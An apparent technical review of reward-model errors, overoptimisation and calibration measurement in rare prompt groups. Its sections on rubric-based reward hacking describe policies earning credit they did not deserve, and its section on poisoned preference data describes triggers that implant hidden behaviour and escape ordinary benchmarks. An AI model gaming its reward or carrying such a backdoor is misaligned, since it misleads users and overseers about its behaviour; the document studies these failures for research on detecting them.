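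Errors can also differ in size between answers to the same prompt. Suppose all 16 answers are equally good again, but eight are in a familiar style, with an error of 0.5, and eight are in an unusual style, with an error of 2. The highest-scoring answer comes from the unusual group about 97% of the time. Optimisation thus favours the kind of answer the reward model scores most erratically, which is the reason for penalising uncertain rewards. A policy doesn't choose its prompts, however, so noisy scores can't draw it towards rare ones, but they do make selection among the answers to those prompts less effective.

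The calculation assumes independent errors. If the reward model overrates all 16 answers by the same amount, the choice doesn't change.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in a related setting, where Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of test questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on separate questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

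Systematic errors can have the same effect as random ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model fits past data almost perfectly, yet the option it rates highest achieves nothing. The model's few errors are on options about which the past data gave little information, and optimising selects those options.

### When more optimisation makes answers worse

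Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the standard measurements of this problem. Human labels were too expensive for so many tests, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

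R = d · (α − β · d), with d = √KL,

where KL measures how far the selected answers have moved from the starting policy's, and α and β depend on the reward model. By this formula, a developer who goes to four times the KL of the peak loses the whole gain. Gao and colleagues had fitted the curve on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000.

The proxy reward models' scores had been rescaled so that the implied probabilities fitted held-out comparisons as well as possible. After optimisation, the proxy scores were still far higher than the gold scores. Good average calibration on ordinary answers evidently doesn't carry over to answers selected for their high scores.

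More training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, limiting the damage without improving the gold score at any given KL. This result could depend on the training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the average gain in true quality is at most

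σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the bound. If 100,000 comparisons are all relevant, that happens at a K of about 12. If only ten are relevant, it happens at about 3. The theory uses a single p for all prompts, so applying it to rare ones is an extrapolation, but it suggests that a limit on KL chosen for common prompts may be much too loose for rare ones.

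They tested the effect of M with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, but with either curve, each extra comparison helps less than the one before.

### Extreme errors

Independent normal errors can explain why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it eventually falls. It may fall because some errors are very large.

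The word "tail" is confusing here because researchers use it for three different things. It can mean rare inputs (such as a question in Welsh about tax law), extreme errors (such as a score that is 50 points too high), or the highest rewards, which belong to the best answers to a prompt. Rare inputs and extreme errors can occur separately, since a rare prompt may get sensible scores and one answer to a common prompt may get an absurd score.

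Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study extreme errors. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true usefulness and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

e^(tx) · P(value > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

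They prove that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average reward as high as you like and a KL as close to zero as you like. For example, suppose the starting policy's score exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A policy that gives answers scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises the average by about 15 points, with a KL of 0.15. A policy that gives answers scoring above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 cases raises the average by the same amount, with a KL of 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a KL of more than 100.

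If the error makes the rewards heavy-tailed while usefulness is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the one training started from. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the policy has hardly drifted from its starting point. However, the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both reward and KL. They argue that the danger is greater if developers cap the KL at a fixed value.

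They also prove that if usefulness and error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty enough makes the policy's answers as useful as you like.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling alone to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

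This is limited good news. The tests measured rewards without isolating the errors in them, which would have required knowing how useful each text was. They also covered only two small models from 2024 or earlier, which are weak evidence about today's models. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though the rewards in these tests looked light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and usefulness are not independent. In their example, usefulness is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one point of average get errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all others are scored exactly. The reward is right on average at every level of usefulness, yet the answers with the highest rewards are nearly all mediocre ones with large positive errors. The paper gives the average usefulness of these answers in the limit as 0. It should be 1, the top of the noisy range,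 but either way usefulness stops improving as the reward rises. A reward model that scores some kinds of answer erratically because it has seen few of them could fail in the same way, even if neither error nor usefulness is heavy-tailed.

### Telling the best answers apart

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, a paper presented at ICLR 2026 by a different team from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*, study the highest rewards. They assume that an answer's reward depends only on its true quality, which they express as a rank from 0 to 1 among the starting policy's answers. After optimisation with a KL penalty of strength β, the policy's average true rank is

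∫ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1)), for u from 0 to 1,

where f⁻¹(u) is the true rank of an answer that the reward model ranks at u. The factor e^(u/β) gives the top of the range nearly all the weight. With β = 0.01, for example, a perfect reward model produces answers that beat 99% of the starting policy's. If it reverses the order of the worst half, the figure is still 99%. If it reverses the best half, the figure is 51%.

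Excellent answers are rare by definition, so a reward model trained on the policy's own answers has few examples to learn from. Stronger language models can supply more, but the reward model may then learn to recognise the stronger model's style. In one experiment, adding 5,000 such answers to ordinary Bradley–Terry training did not make the reward model any better at guiding the policy.

They used rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. To refine a rubric, they scored a pool of strong answers with it, took the top two, asked GPT-4.1 what distinguished them, added that as a criterion, and repeated the process. In one medical case, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the refined rubric included a criterion that the answer call for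 urgent imaging, which only one of them met.

The table shows results for policies trained on medical prompts, along with the rubrics' accuracy on 1,000 training prompts. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Accuracy on stronger answers | Accuracy on weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
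| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Better comparison answers clearly helped. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained with the simpler rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained with the most refined rubrics declined much later. But accuracy on strong answers can't fully explain which policies were better, because the last rubric was slightly less accurate on those answers than the one above it and still produced the better policy. Ties count as errors, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean a rubric did worse than guessing. The HealthBench gains are more independent evidence than the win rates, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics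 and judged the win rates.

Policies can also exploit rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong model checking whether answers met the rubric's criteria. Every 25 steps, they asked three leading models whether the policy deserved credit for the criteria it had newly been credited with meeting. With the weak checker, the share of these credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

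Even a strong checker can't enforce a criterion missing from its rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a run in which a judge using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should mention. The trained policy's answers were longer and made more claims, but they were less factually correct.

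### Poisoned preference data

Someone who can tamper with preference data may be able to create a rare error deliberately. A reward model trained on the poisoned data learns to favour the wrong answer when a certain trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes cases where a trigger in the prompt reverses a reward model's preference between two unchanged answers.

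Corrupting a reward model may not take much data. *SAFER* (2025), a study of safety in reward models, cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data implanted hidden harmful behaviour. That experiment trained a policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, so the figure may not apply to reward models.

Average test scores are nearly useless for detecting failures caused by a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in one of 10,000 test comparisons, a reward model that always fails on it loses at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, and the effect on expected calibration error (ECE) is just as small. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that poisoned preference training increased misbehaviour when the trigger was present, while scores on the ordinary benchmark still improved. An attacker can also choose a trigger that testers are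 unlikely to try.

### Rewards for sounding certain

Errors in the reward model reach people through the answers that a policy learns to give. One well-documented example is the confidence that the policy states in its answers. Leng and colleagues added confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to the answers in about 3,000 pairs from RewardBench. When they attached a high and a low rating to the same answer, the reward model ArmoRM preferred the high rating 97% of the time for good answers and 87% of the time for bad ones.

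ArmoRM chose the better answer in 92% of the original pairs. When the better answer had a low rating and the worse one a high rating, it was right only 41% of the time. The ratings alone made it overconfident by at least 9 points. Another model, trained directly on preferences, was much less sensitive to the ratings. When the answers were identical, it chose the one with the high rating about 60% of the time.

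To correct the bias, Leng and colleagues trained a reward model further to prefer high confidence ratings on good answers and low ones on bad answers. They then trained policies with the original and the corrected reward model, using the same prompts. Across two base models, six data sets and two ways of asking, the policy trained with the corrected reward model had a lower calibration error in all 24 comparisons. On science questions answered directly, the Llama policy's error was 9.6% with the original reward model and 2.7% with the corrected one. This is strong evidence that the reward model's bias affects what users are told.

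The paper's broader claim that ordinary reinforcement learning worsens calibration is less well supported. The policy's calibration error rose after reinforcement learning in 11 of 24 comparisons and fell in the other 13. The effect is clearer when some training prompts ask for a confidence rating, because the reward model then has ratings to reward. With those prompts, the error rose in 15 comparisons, fell in eight and stayed the same in one.

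Leng and colleagues also tried leaving the reward model alone and correcting its output. They remove the rating, score the bare answer, and add

2 · (score − running average) · (stated confidence − 0.5).

If the policy states 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8, and an answer one point below average loses 0.8. This adjustment also lowered the policies' calibration error in most tests, but it relies on the reward model's original score being right. If the reward model overrates a wrong answer to an unusual question, the formula rewards the policy for stating high confidence in that answer.

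### Different rewards for different users

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested whether a reward model scores the same answer differently depending on who asks. They paired prompts that differed only in whether a person was black or white, or female or male, and used pairs where this should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers kept answers with no demographic words that would need changing, and scored each one under both prompts with a Skywork reward model.

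| Change in the prompt | Average difference in score | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| White instead of black | +0.243 | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Male instead of female | +0.236 | +0.379 | +0.088 |

Identical answers scored about 0.24 higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. This constant part has no effect on GRPO, the reinforcement learning method the researchers used, because GRPO compares each answer's score only with scores for the same prompt, which all rise by the same amount. It could still do harm if a developer compared scores across prompts, for instance by discarding training examples below a fixed score.

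The rest of the bias does affect training. Answers scored higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus changes the margins between answers to the same prompt, so GRPO rewards the policy for tailoring its answers to the person's race or gender. The bonus would move a 50% preference only to about 52% for race and 54% for gender, but reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly.

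To test the cumulative effect, Demir and colleagues started from a 4-billion-parameter policy that they had fine-tuned on text without demographic references. At first, the reward model scored answers written for either group about equally under the same prompt. After the policy had trained for 1,000 steps with ordinary GRPO, the reward model gave clearly higher scores to the answers written for the group in the prompt. AI judges found more stereotypes, more differences in advice and tone, and more unrequested comments about race or gender. The gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, also grew.

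The researchers' best remedy swaps words such as "he" and "she", scores both groups' answers under the same prompt, and rewards the policy for keeping the two groups' average scores close. This slowed the growth of the bias but didn't stop it. Under a weaker remedy, the policy answered a question about the role of a female change management executive largely by discussing gender inclusion, but gave mostly general management advice when the executive was male.

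The study provides unusually complete evidence linking reward to behaviour, but it tested only one reward model and one small policy, and its AI judges agreed only modestly with each other. A standard multiple-choice test of bias did not detect any of the damage. The study didn't compare the reward model's confidence with human choices, and prompts mentioning race or gender aren't necessarily rare. Still, it shows how a small error in the reward margins for one group can grow into a visible difference in the answers its members get.

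### Rare medical and crisis conversations

Less evidence exists for the most worrying cases. Suppose someone describes unusual symptoms, or hints at suicide in words that rarely appear in the preference data. A reward model might score a fluent, reassuring reply 2 points higher than one that asks a question or urges immediate help. Reinforcement learning would then make the reassuring reply much more likely, and the person might not be able to tell that it was wrong.

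There is some evidence for each step of this account. Reward models have scored certain-sounding answers above correct ones, and Anthropic's early one confidently scored a polished false answer above an honest admission of ignorance. The model that Peng and colleagues trained on users' reactions usually scored compliance with dangerous requests above refusal when the labels weren't corrected. Policies trained on medical rubrics have learned to get credit they didn't deserve. But these results come from benchmarks and training experiments, mostly with AI judges, and none of them shows that a reward model's overconfidence on a rare conversation led to an injury.

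Such harm would be hard to trace to the reward model even if it were common. A bad reply in a crisis could also come from pretraining, a lack of medical knowledge or the developer's instructions, and other safety measures could prevent a bad reply even when the reward model is wrong. A direct test would be to train two policies that differ only in whether experts had corrected the reward model on rare medical and crisis cases. Clinicians would then compare the replies without knowing which policy wrote them.

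## Measuring calibration in rare groups

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all comparisons, so if experts corrected a reward model's errors on rare crisis conversations, ECE would change little in absolute terms. If the model is 1 point off on the common 95% of comparisons and 25 points overconfident on the rare 5%, its ECE is 2.2 points. Removing the entire 25-point error would lower ECE by only 1.25 points.

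The pooled error can be even smaller than that, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel when they fall in the same bin. For example, a model might give 80% confidence on each of 1,000 pairs and be right on 738 of the 900 common pairs (82%) and 62 of the 100 rare ones (62%). It is right on 800 in total, so the bin's error is zero, although the model is overconfident by 18 points on the rare pairs.

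Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case of this. They estimated how likely answers by the language model Qwen3-8B were to be correct. Among computer-security questions with estimates between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy 74.7%. But when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, accuracy was only 50.0%, at 75.6% confidence. For the remaining answers it was 90.6%, at 76.4%. These percentages correspond to 17 right out of 34 and 48 out of 53, so the groups are small, but the differences are too large to be plausible as chance in either one taken alone. (Anyone who tries enough ways of splitting the data will find some striking split, though, and the researchers chose this one as an illustration.)

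### Common and rare classes

Researchers in image classification have dealt with this problem for years, because a few kinds of object supply most of their photographs. One of their tools is class-wise calibration error, which Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, define as

(1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk / N) · |accuracy_bk − confidence_bk|.

K is the number of classes, N the number of images, and n_bk the number of predictions for class k that fall in bin b. Each class has equal weight, regardless of how rare it is.

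A correction can look much more effective under one calibration measure than under another. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Nixon and colleagues replaced each confidence with the measured accuracy of its bin. The ordinary ECE fell from 6.7% to 1.5%, but a class-by-class version fell only from 22.4% to 18.1%. Part of the remaining 18.1% is probably noise, since dividing the images among 1,000 classes leaves few in each bin.

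Class-wise error can also look far too small. Islam, Seenivasan and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Distribution-Aware Calibration for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, trained a classifier on 100 classes, the largest of which had 100 times as many images as the smallest. Its ECE was 32.8%, but its class-wise error was only 0.8%, because the class-wise formula counts all 100 probabilities for each image, and nearly all of them are close to zero and about right. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out the tiny probabilities.

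Another tool is a balanced test set, which has the same number of images in each class. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) uses one and reports accuracy separately for classes with more than 100 training images, 20 to 100, and fewer than 20. On a version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 training images per class, an ordinary network had an overall accuracy of 20.9%, but its accuracy was 40.9% on the first group, 10.7% on the second and 0.4% on the third.

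Chen and Su (2023), in *Transfer Knowledge from Head to Tail*, compared calibration on a long-tailed validation set and a balanced test set. Overconfidence was worse on the balanced set, and a temperature chosen on the validation set didn't fully remove it. Like Islam and colleagues, they also write that models trained on long-tailed data are more overconfident about *head* classes. This surprising result depends on how the mistakes are grouped. Suppose a classifier is given 100 photographs of dogs, which were common in training, and 100 of wolves, which were rare. It is always 90% confident and labels 95 of the dogs and 60 of the wolves "dog".

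| Group | Photographs | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "dog" | 155 | 61.3% | 28.7 points |
| Labelled "wolf" | 45 | 88.9% | 1.1 points |
| Really dogs | 100 | 95.0% | −5.0 points |
| Really wolves | 100 | 40.0% | 50.0 points |

The same mistakes count as overconfidence about dogs in the top half of the table and as overconfidence on wolves in the bottom half. If there were 1,000 dogs and 10 wolves, 99.4% of the "dog" labels would be right, and the classifier would look underconfident.

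### A preference pair has no class

These tools don't apply directly to reward models, because neither label in a comparison is rare. The labels are "the first answer is better" and "the second answer is better", and swapping the answers turns one into the other.

Swapping the two answers also makes signed errors cancel. Let p be the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer, and let y be 1 if the labeller preferred it and 0 otherwise. The error is p − y. After a swap it is (1 − p) − (1 − y), which equals −(p − y). If we count every pair in both orders, the average signed error is zero no matter how bad the reward model is.

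Researchers therefore need to order the answers by a rule that doesn't use the label. To measure overconfidence, they can put the higher-scored answer first, so that the average error equals confidence minus accuracy. To detect a bias towards long answers, they can put the longer one first. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), a study of language models that compare answers, can order the answers by the names of the models that wrote them. It then groups pairs by properties such as whether the first answer is longer than the second.

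Rarity, too, has to be defined using only the prompt and the two answers. A pair should stay in the same group when its answers are swapped, as it does with "the prompt is in Welsh" or "at least one answer is in dialect". Sorting pairs by whether people chose the unusual answer would repeat the problem with the wolves, because it would select pairs partly by whether the reward model got them right.

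### Ways to define a rare group

Language and topic tags are the easiest to understand, but a language tag can lump together very different cases. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) tested 12 models and found them significantly worse calibrated on language-specific questions than on general ones, so a test set of translated general questions could miss much of the problem. A poor result in a rare language is also hard to interpret without a result from a common language to compare it with. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that Llama 3 was calibrated only in English. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English, so rarity can't be the whole explanation for its overconfidence.

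If prompts have no tags, an embedding model can turn each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a clustering program can group prompts with similar embeddings. Fedorova and colleagues suggest using embeddings to build topic groups. But the clusters may reflect style or length more than subject, and an unusual prompt may have no cluster of its own. The program then puts it in the nearest large cluster, where averaging hides its errors.

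Local density, the number of training examples that resemble a test case, measures rarity without fixed clusters. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* used it for face recognition, where the people in the test photographs didn't appear in the training data, and counted training photographs with a similarity score above 0.7. An ordinary network identified 80.6% of faces with at least five similar training photographs, 72.0% with two to four, 84.6% with exactly one and 77.7% with none, so accuracy did not consistently fall as the number of similar photographs fell. For a reward model, the count would also leave out whatever the base model learned in pretraining, and outsiders can make it only if the developer publishes the preference data.

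For value conflicts, the natural way to group test cases is by the pair of values at stake. The list of 3,307 values used in the stress tests of model specifications gives almost 5.5 million possible pairs, so most would have no test cases and researchers would have to merge them into broader conflicts, such as privacy against safety. Someone also has to decide which values each request involves. If a language model does this, its mistakes may resemble those of a reward model built on a similar base, and the group would leave out conflicts that both models miss.

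No single definition of a rare group is reliable, so it is sensible to use at least two. If a reward model is overconfident both on pairs tagged as medical and on pairs with few neighbours in the training data, researchers can check whether the medical pairs with few neighbours account for both results.

### Measuring the gap in one group

A team that has chosen its definitions could proceed as follows:

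1. Write down the groups, the rule that assigns pairs to them, and the smallest gap that would matter, before computing any results.
2. Sample each group separately. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to a group, a random sample needs about 246,000 prompts to include 246 of them.
3. Have several people label each pair without seeing the scores.
4. Subtract the share of labels that agree with the reward model's choice from its average confidence. Keep the sign, since overconfidence and underconfidence need different corrections.
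5. Report an interval around the gap, widened to allow for the number of groups tested.

The size of the sample follows from the standard error of a proportion,

SE = √(p · (1 − p) / n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of independent pairs with one label each. At 80% accuracy, 50 pairs give a standard error of 5.7 points, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 11 points, either way. An interval of ±5 points takes 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246 pairs. Even then, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points needs about 500.

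The usual interval, based on the normal distribution, is unreliable for small groups. If a model is right on all 20 pairs in a group, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 questions in which intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. It recommends the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian one. For 20 right out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 40 out of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%, so a model with 90% average confidence on those pairs would be overconfident by between 1 and 23 percentage points.

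Both the formula and the Wilson interval assume independent pairs. If labellers rank four answers to one prompt, the six resulting pairs share that prompt and reuse the same answers, so they aren't independent. If errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, 246 such pairs provide only about as much information as 98 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual adjustment for clustered questions also gives misleading intervals in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

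When new pairs are hard to find, collecting several labels per pair can make the estimate more precise. Suppose people agree with the model's choice 95% of the time on half the pairs and 65% of the time on the other half. With 50 pairs, the standard error is 5.7 points with one label each and 3.2 with five. Spending the same 250 labels on 250 different pairs would lower it to 2.5, so more pairs are better if the team can get them. If people are unanimous on every pair, repeated labels don't narrow the confidence interval, but the team learns that the model is wrong on the pairs where it differs from the labels, and that people aren't split on them.

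The votes should stay as shares, since a model that predicts the shares exactly can still have a high ECE against the majority's choice, as Baan and colleagues showed. More data doesn't reduce this error. In a simulation in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026), a model whose predictions matched probabilistic labels exactly had an ordinary ECE of about 0.115 at every sample size from 500 to 10,000. With the shares, a team can plot a histogram of the signed error on each pair, as *Know What You Don't Know* does for partly finished solutions to mathematical problems. Some of its histograms had a peak near an error of +1, from solutions that the process reward model rated almost certain to succeed but that almost never did. A histogram can show whether an average gap of 20 points comes from a few errors like these or from a small excess on every pair.

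Testing many groups produces false alarms. If a reward model is perfectly calibrated in 20 groups and a team tests each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks miscalibrated, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20, but each group then needs about 585 pairs instead of 246 to keep the interval at ±5 points. It is therefore better to choose a short list of groups in advance than a long one.

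### Why ECE is too high in small groups

It is tempting to compute ECE in each group and compare the results, but ECE is biased upwards in small samples. It adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins can't cancel. Take a perfectly calibrated reward model whose confidence is always close to 80%, and sort its predictions into ten bins of equal size. A bin with five pairs can't have an accuracy of 80% unless exactly four are right, and any other result adds to the error. On average, ECE comes out as follows:

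| Pairs in the group | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13.1 points |
| 200 | 7.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point |

A rare group with 50 pairs would therefore seem 12 points worse calibrated than a common one with 10,000, even though the model is perfectly calibrated on both. It is fairer to draw many random samples of 50 pairs from the common group and check how often their ECE is at least as high as the rare group's.

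*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain et al., 2020) measured the bias in ECE by simulating models whose true calibration error was known. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least reliable for confirming that a correction has worked. With fewer than 500 samples, a true error had to exceed 10 percentage points to be reliably detectable, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 samples. A group's overall signed gap needs less data because it is a single average with no bins, but overconfidence at some confidence levels can cancel out underconfidence at others.

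Adaptive bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, had less bias than bins of equal width. Roelofs and colleagues also propose choosing the number of bins automatically, starting with two and adding more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The 2026 paper *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* uses this method for all its calibration measurements. The method assumes that higher confidence means higher accuracy, which Roelofs and colleagues justify for data like the training data. In a rare group, a reward model might be least accurate where it is most confident, for instance on fluent falsehoods. The method would then stop at very few bins, and averaging within them would hide the failure.

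*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by splitting the data. It learns a correction to the confidences on one part and measures how much the correction helps on the other. A badly learned correction can only lower the estimate, so the method is more likely to miss miscalibration than to report it where there is none, and with 50 pairs it may well miss it.

### Many overlapping groups

A single prompt can be medical, in Welsh and about a conflict between privacy and safety. A model can be calibrated on medical prompts as a whole and on Welsh prompts as a whole but still be overconfident on medical prompts in Welsh. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a stricter requirement called multicalibration, motivated by fairness. For example, a lender might give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying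 a loan. These predictions can be calibrated for the community on average, but they harm the members who would repay.

A predictor is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated in every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. For each group S and each predicted probability v, the average true probability among members of S who receive the prediction v must be within α of v, with a small allowance for sets with very few members. The algorithm looks for a group and a prediction that violate this, shifts those predictions towards the measured rate, and repeats until it finds no more violations. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the resulting predictor's squared error is at most slightly higher than the original's.

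Their guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a share γ of the population, and the number of labelled examples it needs grows at most in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5).

Going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles this bound, while making the smallest group ten times rarer multiplies it by 32. Multicalibration therefore makes it practical to check many groups, but it doesn't make up for a lack of labels in a rare one.

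In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) measure calibration across groups with a single number, without using bins. For each group, they sort the predictions by probability and keep a running total of label minus prediction, divided by the group's size. The distance between the highest and lowest points of this total measures miscalibration. They divide this distance by the noise expected from a perfectly calibrated model and report the largest result over all groups. They found that without this division, the results were mostly noise from small groups.

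The division also gives very rare groups little weight. The model in the earlier example is about 1 point off overall and 25 points overconfident on a rare group. If that group makes up 5% of the data, its noise is about 4.5 times that of the whole data set, so its error counts as 25 / 4.5 = 5.6 points and determines the result. If it makes up 0.1%, the factor is 32 and the error counts as 0.8 points, less than the overall error. Yet in a data set of a million comparisons, that group would still contain 1,000 pairs, enough to clearly establish a 25-point gap. Anyone concerned with rare cases therefore needs the results for every group as well as the maximum.

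Researchers have begun to apply multicalibration to preference judgements. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* asked a language model with 30 billion parameters how confident it was that one answer was better than another, then corrected its stated confidence using human labels from five data sets. Without being given the groups, the method reduced the worst error by a median of 64% in groups defined by answer position, 60% in groups defined by length, and 46% in groups defined by the model family that wrote the answers. The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. Supplying the groups explicitly reduced the length-related error by a further 32% on average.

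The method needs only a confidence for each pair, so it should also work with a reward model's margins, but the study didn't test a reward model, and its groups were common. The remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest data set (73,900 comparisons) and 13.4% on the smallest (709), although some of that difference is noise in the measure. According to the paper, the method's guarantees are weaker for rare groups. The permitted error in a named group grows roughly with one over the square root of the group's share, so a group that is 100 times rarer gets a guarantee about ten times looser.

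The correction also represents comparisons in a way that works poorly for rare prompts. It subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's, which removes most of what the two answers share. Two answers about Welsh tax law share a language and a subject, so the difference between their embeddings may contain little information about how unusual the prompt was. A developer could add that information as a tag.

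Fedorova and colleagues improved calibration across topics using only features of the model's written reasoning, such as expressions of doubt, without telling the method what the topics were. The groups used to improve calibration therefore need not be the ones people care about. Combining these features with topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topics alone. If reward models make similar mistakes across topics, for example by overrating answers that sound certain, labels from common topics could help reveal overconfidence in rare ones. Researchers would still need some labels from the rare topic to check that the pattern holds there.

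## Estimating a reward model's uncertainty without new labels

When nobody has labelled a rare kind of comparison, a developer can still try to find out how well the existing data support the reward model's scores. The same margin means the same confidence however little evidence is behind it, so an uncertainty estimate adds a second number, u, for how far off a score might be.

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to compute u. In each, an answer with score r gets an interval from r − β · u to r + β · u, where β sets the width. The intervals for two answers then give bounds on the probability that people prefer a to b:

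lowest p = σ((r_a − β · u_a) − (r_b + β · u_b))

highest p = σ((r_a + β · u_a) − (r_b − β · u_b)).

Suppose the scores are 3 and 1, and β is 2. The confidence computed from the margin is 88%, regardless of u. If u is 0.25 for both answers, the probability lies between 73% and 95%. If u is 1 for both, it lies between 12% and 99.8%, so the data don't establish which answer is better. The wide interval means that the 88% is poorly supported, but the true probability could be higher or lower.

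### Heads, adapters and dropout

Three of the methods produce several scores for the same answer and measure how much they differ.

The cheapest is an ensemble of small heads. Developers freeze a language model and train a number of small networks, called heads, to turn its hidden states into scores. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads with two layers of 128 units each. With K heads, the score and its uncertainty are the mean and standard deviation of their outputs:

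r = (1/K) · Σ r_k

u = √(Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1)).

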